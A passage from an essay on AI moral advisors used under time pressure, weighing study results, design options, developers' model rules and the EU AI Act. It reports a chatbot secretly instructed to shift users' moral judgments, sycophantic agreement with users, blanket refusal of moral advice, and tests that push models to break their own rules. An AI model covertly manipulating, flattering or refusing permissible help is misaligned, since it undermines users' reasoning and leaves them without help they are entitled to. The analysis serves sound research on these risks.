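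A conversational advisor can also steer people towards a conclusion. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. It pushed for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint of a nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below:

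| Direction of the chatbot's influence | Before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Towards strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Ratings did not change for acts paired with a neutral conversation. Those ratings started near the midpoint on average, which makes them a poor check on regression to the mean, but Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled it out. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants did not notice the influence.

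This chatbot was instructed to persuade. A Socratic advisor isn't, but it still has to choose what to ask. If it asks the son only about his father's safety, he may end up favouring the care home even though the advisor never recommended it. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias towards particular values, yet they also expect such a system to be more persuasive than a human conversation partner. A more persuasive system could do more harm if its choice of questions is biased.

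Under time pressure, the likely failure is simpler. The son may abandon the conversation halfway through, or give whatever answers will end it soonest.

Questions may also do little to help people who know what is right but are tempted not to do it. Lara and Deckers accept that their advisor cannot directly correct a weak will, but they hope better arguments would indirectly strengthen people's motivation.

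Experiments with robot advisors give little support to that hope. Boyoung Kim and colleagues gave people a chance to earn extra money by cheating, and had a robot encourage some of them to be honest. The robot appealed to a rule, to the kind of person they wanted to be, or to the duties of their role. *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021) found that its advice was not effective overall. *Can robot advisers encourage honesty?* (2024), which covered three studies with 1,693 people, also found that the advice did not deter cheating. Participants who credited the robot with more moral capacity were more likely to cheat, perhaps because they resented being lectured. A Socratic robot that asked questions instead of giving advice might do better, but these studies provide no evidence that it would.

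### Three simpler designs

Tossell and colleagues recommend showing people competing considerations together, after finding that many cadets reversed their answers when the same advisor gave them opposite advice. If people see both considerations at once, neither gains an advantage from coming last. But the experiment did not test this design, because every cadet received the recommendations one after the other.

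Lara and Deckers describe an older example, a teaching program about Dax Cowart, a burn victim who wanted to stop his treatment. The program showed interviews with Cowart and with his doctor, lawyer and mother, and repeatedly asked users whether doctors should grant his wish. This works well if the user has an hour, but a hurried user may read only the first consideration or the one they like. A balanced list can also make a weak consideration look as important as a strong one.

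An advisor could also look for an option the user has missed, such as the son arranging a two-week trial stay. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) examines such compromises and warns that they can be persuasive while reflecting a model's own priorities. A compromise may also appeal to a hurried user mainly because it postpones the hard choice.

Asking for the user's view first gives people a chance to think before an AI's answer can influence them, and it takes only a few seconds. But it also creates a risk of sycophancy. If a son types that he prefers a care home for his parent, a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may recommend the care home because he prefers it. A designer could avoid this by recording his answer on the screen and hiding it from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

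**Declining to give a verdict.** Krügel and colleagues consider training chatbots to refuse moral advice. They report that ChatGPT, which gave opposite answers to the trolley dilemma in 2022, later recognised the dilemma and stopped recommending either option. But everyday moral questions are harder to recognise, because they often look like questions about work, money or family. Krügel and colleagues write that a chatbot that declined all of them would be "fairly useless".

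Refusing to give moral advice is safest when the user has time to ask someone else. In an emergency, people who are refused may end up doing nothing or turn to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. They may also take the refusal as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found readers often did with neutral replies.

### One hurried decision in two designs

Suppose the care home phones the son to say that another family wants the room, and gives him ten minutes to decide. Here is what he might see if he consulted an advisor that applies his values or one that asks questions:

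| Time left | Advisor that applies his values | Socratic advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | The values he entered last spring, with his father's safety first and his father's wishes second | A request for his own answer and his main reason. He types that he will accept because his father isn't safe alone. |
| 8 minutes | A ranking that puts the care home first, with a 78% match, and paid carers at home second, with 71% | A question about how often his father has fallen |
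| 6 minutes | A link to the reasoning behind the ranking, which he doesn't open. He phones the home and accepts. | A question about whether his father has agreed |
| 4 minutes | A message offering to help with the move | A question about whether he could reverse the decision. He phones the home and learns that he can cancel within a week. |
| 0 minutes | No further message | A reminder to discuss the room with his father. He has accepted it, but plans to cancel if his father objects. |

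The advisor that applies the son's values gives him an answer in time, but the seven-point gap in its ranking makes the result look more certain than it is. If he had given his father's wishes top priority, paid carers might have ranked first. The screen doesn't prompt him to find out what his father wants now.

The Socratic advisor helps him discover that he can cancel, which makes the decision much less risky. But it asks about cancelling with only four minutes left, and he might lose the room if he typed more slowly. A better version would begin by asking whether he can extend the deadline or undo the decision. Those questions are useful in almost any hurried dilemma, and the advisor can use the answers to judge how many other questions it has time to ask.

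### Testing the usual safeguards

Designers can add safeguards to any of these advisors. The easiest is a label identifying the advice as AI-generated, but labels do little to reduce its influence. Explanations do little to make advice more persuasive, though they can make it look better. In the 2025 footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they were no more likely to follow it. An explanation helps users catch mistakes only if it includes something they can check.

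Stronger measures make people do something before they can accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them with 199 people choosing ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's recommendation. Others had to wait for it to appear, or click to see it. Participants in these groups followed wrong recommendations less often than those who saw the recommendation and an explanation straight away.

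The designs that reduced over-reliance most were also the ones people liked least, which gives companies a reason not to use them. These designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Exhausted people may respond more like the second group, although the experiment did not test this.

Swaroop and colleagues' later experiment with logic puzzles about medicines suggests that deciding first can also help people who are short of time.

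A 2026 experiment at Penn State compared warnings with verification tools. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the study, in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar asked 477 people to try out a health assistant that gave false information. One of its claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers varied what participants saw with the answer:

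- an icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a verification button that they had to click to continue
- a verification button that they could ignore
- no warning or button

The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the option clicked. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the required button is a fairer test of whether verification itself makes people sceptical.

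The results on pauses, deciding first and verification all come from non-moral tasks with answers that researchers could check. The son could use a verification button to check whether the care home accepts people with his father's condition, but he could not look up whether he ought to choose it. A moral advisor could still separate its factual claims from its moral ones and offer the button for the factual ones.

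Researchers have much less evidence on how a system's design affects moral reasoning. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) notes that studies usually measure whether people changed their decision or how they saw the AI, not how they reasoned during the conversation. A safeguard could therefore appear to work because fewer people followed the advice, even if they were rejecting good and bad advice alike.

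### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they want their models to follow. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as an evolving combination of background values and explicit rules. An earlier version, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, encouraged models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda.

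The 2025 versions of the Model Spec also tell models not to steer users by emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others, or by refusing to discuss controversial topics. Models should not flatter users or always agree with them, and their answers to factual questions should not depend on how the user words the question.

Companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can add their own instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes an earlier version of the spec, which gives OpenAI's platform rules the most authority, followed by the app developer's instructions and then the user's. Someone who asks an app for moral advice may therefore not know whose instructions shaped the answer.

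Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This mainly applies to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly. The rule also allows Claude to recommend an option when someone asks a private question about a care home, since that is not a public controversy of this kind.

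Under the constitution, Claude should also protect people's ability to reason for themselves and consider whether they would endorse relying on Claude if they thought about it. The son might want help with the facts and the phone calls but not want a chatbot to decide what he owes his father. If he is in a hurry, Claude may have to guess which kinds of help he would endorse.

Written instructions do not guarantee that a model will follow them. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against their developers' published rules, using direct requests and attempts to make them break a rule. GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the strict rules that applied to it in OpenAI's Model Spec. One Claude model failed 0% of the strict rules in Anthropic's constitution, and another failed 9.1%.

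These figures do not establish that Anthropic's training works better, because the two documents contain different rules and GPT-4o is an old model. After accounting for each document's difficulty, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that models followed their own developer's rules better than other models did. The figures also depend on a Claude model's judgment of the answers. Two judges from other companies ranked the models in the same order, but one model's overall score varied by as much as 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the judge.

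The test covered many kinds of rules, so it does not show how often models follow rules about moral advice. Other research gives reason for doubt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' moral judgments depend on how people present a dilemma, and most of the chatbot advisors in the donation experiment affirmed what the user was inclined to do. Someone in a hurry is more likely to describe a problem briefly and from one side, which makes both weaknesses more dangerous.

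### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for some systems that advise people. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware that they may rely on a system automatically or too much (automation bias), particularly when it gives recommendations for human decisions. Awareness alone may not help, because warnings have performed poorly in experiments. But the article requires effective oversight, so a company that adds a warning and gives the overseer no time to act on it would have trouble arguing that it has complied.

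The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended use. The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, education, credit, policing, courts and the triage of emergency patients. Safety components of some regulated products, and certain medical devices, also qualify. The Act could well cover the software that ranked patients for the hospital manager. It probably would not cover the son's chatbot, because the developer did not build it for any of the listed uses. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to purely military versions of the drone advisors.

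Ordinary chatbot conversations mostly come under Article 50 instead. Rhodes and Singer explain that it requires companies to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The son would therefore get a label saying that the advice comes from an AI, which is one of the weakest safeguards.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, to give companies and regulators more time to prepare.

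### Preparing before the pressure starts

Safeguards that protect reflection take time, and the delay can do harm. A safeguard that suits a care-home decision could therefore be dangerous in an ambulance. Suppose an advisor gives bad recommendations in 10 cases out of 100, and a five-minute check catches half of them, preventing five mistakes. If missing the chance to act is as bad as making a mistake, the check is worthwhile when the delay causes two people to miss their chance, but it does more harm than good when eight people do.

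People could avoid this trade-off by doing the slow thinking in advance. Krügel and colleagues want people to acquire ethical literacy as well as digital literacy. Digital literacy includes knowing that a chatbot can argue convincingly for either side. Ethical literacy would give people a firmer moral position of their own and make them less inclined to accept any advice that relieves them of a hard choice.

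Krügel and colleagues' results suggest why digital literacy may not be enough. Participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than a human moral advisor's, but followed both about equally. They have not tested whether ethical education would change this. Firm convictions could also make people reject good advice, so a course in ethical literacy should teach them to weigh objections as well as to hold a position.

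People can also prepare for a particular decision. The son could have used a Socratic advisor months earlier, together with his father and sister, when nobody was waiting for an answer. They might have agreed to accept a room if the father fell twice in a month, provided he could come home after a trial stay. When the care home phoned, the son would only have had to check whether those conditions were met. He would also have found it harder to base the decision on his salary, because his sister would have known what they had agreed.

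This resembles Giubilini and Savulescu's design, since someone chooses the values calmly and applies them quickly later. But here the people affected help choose the values, and the agreement covers a specific situation instead of ranking values in general.

Hospitals could add rehearsals in which managers practise with a ranking system that contains planted errors, such as a week-old blood test, until they know which two or three details to check first. Managers could also agree on who may override the ranking and what to do when no doctor is available. On a real night shift, the system could show those details beside its recommendation instead of starting a long conversation.

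People who write agreed rules cannot foresee everything. The son's father may change his mind, or a patient may have a condition the rules don't cover. Such rules therefore need a review date and a way to make exceptions. Someone under pressure may still misuse an exception, but asking for a one-sentence reason takes only seconds and gives others something to examine afterwards.
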